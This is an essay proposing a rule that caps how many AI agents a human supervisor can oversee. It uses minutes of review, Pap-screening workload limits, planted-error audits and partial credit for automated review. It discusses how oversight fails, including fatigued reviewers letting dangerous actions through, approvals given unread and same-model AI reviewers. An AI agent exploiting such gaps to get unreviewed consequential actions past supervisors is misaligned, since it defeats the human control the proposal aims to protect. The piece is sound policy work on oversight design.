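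Only the time a supervisor has for review should count in setting the cap. In a proposed revision of New York's laboratory standards, the Wadsworth Center (2026), the state's public health laboratory, excludes breaks and other duties from the hours used to calculate a screener's limit. Under the same rule, a supervisor who spent half of each hour in meetings would have 21 minutes for reviews, enough for three of the agents in the first example.

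The ban on averaging matters because requests don't arrive evenly. Suppose seven agents take 42 actions in an hour, and each action has an independent 20% chance of needing review. The review work will exceed 42 minutes in about 47% of hours and 60 minutes in about 6%. With five agents, it will exceed 42 minutes in about 13% of hours. A company would therefore have to assign fewer than seven agents to each supervisor, or let its agents wait often.

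Supervisors could still share requests, as anesthesiologists share their rooms, but the company could not average the workload across a team. The average could look acceptable while one person had 80 minutes of work in an hour. A fault that affects many agents at once could overwhelm even a team that shares its requests, so the rule also makes the agents wait.

The third provision depends on what counts as consequential. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that a step that only reads information may need no interruption, while one that changes something may need confirmation first. The rule could define a consequential action as any step that might cause serious harm and the company can't reliably undo, such as sending a payment. Reading a password can also qualify if the agent is able to send it to someone.

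Companies will want to classify actions as reversible, but they should first have to demonstrate that they can reverse them. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency stops and rollbacks might not work with agents.

The fourth provision follows residency training and, more loosely, the Utah pilot. While all six of an agent's hourly actions need review, a supervisor can cover only one agent. Once testing has reduced the share that needs review to 20%, the supervisor can cover seven agents in the same 42 minutes. The company can assign more agents to each supervisor by showing that the agents are reliable, and the supervisor's workload stays the same.

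*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, so that investigators can tell from the logs which of several otherwise identical agents took an action. It also recommends that organizations track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often reviewers overrule an agent.

Software could check this limit much more easily than laboratories check theirs. Bredt had never seen a laboratory catch its own screener exceeding the limit, partly because someone had to work out the allowance for each person's hours with a calculator. When inspectors find a breach, the laboratory must rescreen every slide the person examined that day. A company that overloaded a supervisor could similarly have to repeat that day's reviews. This would uncover mistakes that were still spreading, though it would not reverse a payment.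 The more approvals the supervisor had hurried, the more work the company would have to repeat.

### Objections to a cap

Any number in a law about AI may be out of date within months. Counting minutes accounts for faster agents, but new tools may shorten a proper review, and new kinds of action may need standard times that nobody has measured. With the Pap test limit, regulators didn't settle how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review until 2010, seven years after the screening device arrived. A legislature could avoid some of this delay by putting the method in the law and letting a regulator update the standard times. It could also require companies to repeat their tests every six months and after each change of model.

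The objection about lost output is harder to answer. In the example, seven agents take a total of 42 actions an hour. If they double their speed, the supervisor can cover only half as many agents, and the total is still 42. Faster agents therefore don't increase the company's output unless less of their work needs review or each review takes less time. If a supervisor costs $70 an hour, review adds about $1.67 to the cost of each action, which is trivial for a large payment but prohibitive for a routine email.

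Fortin (2026) reports in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* that Anthropic found its employees' interactive sessions with agents were idle for about that share of the time. Neely points out that this includes time when the person has gone home for the night, so waiting delays work less than the figure suggests. Fortin also reports that reading everything the agents wrote would take even nontechnical staff more than half their working week. A rule requiring them to read all of it would therefore leave them less than half the week for other work.

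Requiring too many approvals can also make agents less safe. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or hurried requests can reduce both the quality of review and the benefit of using agents. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then grows steadily less so. Out of 125 actions, the safest policy sent 64% to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

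The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how fast real people tire. It supports limiting the number of requests as well as choosing them carefully. Under the model rule, agents can read, search and draft freely, and a company can reduce the number of approvals needed by making actions easier to undo. If it cut the share of actions needing review from 20% to 10%, one supervisor could cover 84 actions an hour. Some work would still stop where supervisors were scarce, as happened with beds in California's psychiatric hospitals, but that is acceptable for actions that could do serious and permanent harm.

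A supervisor with only three agents can still approve everything unread. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* explains that even willing people struggle because they are often trying to get their own work done with the agent while also judging its accuracy, its safety and the possible consequences of each step. A supervisor could also meet a minimum review time by spending five minutes on the agent's own summary, which is not much of a review, so supervisors need access to the underlying files and data.

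A cap can't make supervisors pay attention, but a company can measure whether they do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the requests and comparing how many errors reviewers catch under their normal load with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. The supervisor in the example handles about 59 reviews in seven hours. Planting one error a day would give about 20 a month, enough to distinguish a supervisor who catches 18 from one who catches 10.

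The planted errors should look like real ones and come without warning. Moriarty says the formal proficiency tests for Pap screeners use unusually clear slides and have mainly made screeners better at taking the tests.

Some companies will want to replace most human review with AI review. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a mixture of the two that Alibaba tried. The company assigned a human supervisor to each of its AI agent's customer service chats. Because people could monitor only so much, software also followed the chats and flagged those at risk of failing. Supervisors could also take over a chat on their own judgment, so the software did not make the final decision.

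Removing the person altogether is riskier. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research finding that human oversight falls furthest behind on tasks that are easy to perform but hard to verify. An automated reviewer may also do poorly on these tasks, especially if it runs on the same model as the agent. Neely recommends using a different system for the second check.

Pap screening also shows that automation can stop helping when workloads get too high. Elsheikh describes a review of earlier studies in which the device helped people find more serious abnormalities when they screened between 60 and 103 slides a day, but not when they screened more. The device improved accuracy only while people used some of the time it saved to look more carefully.

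A cap can give partial credit for automated review. Suppose half the reviews in the first example concern actions that aren't consequential, and tests show that software can safely clear them. If a person rechecks 10% of what the software clears, as laboratories do with Pap tests that look normal, each agent would need 3.3 minutes of human review an hour instead of six. The supervisor could then cover 12 agents instead of seven. If rechecking began to reveal serious mistakes, the company would have to return those actions to human review, and the number of agents would fall.
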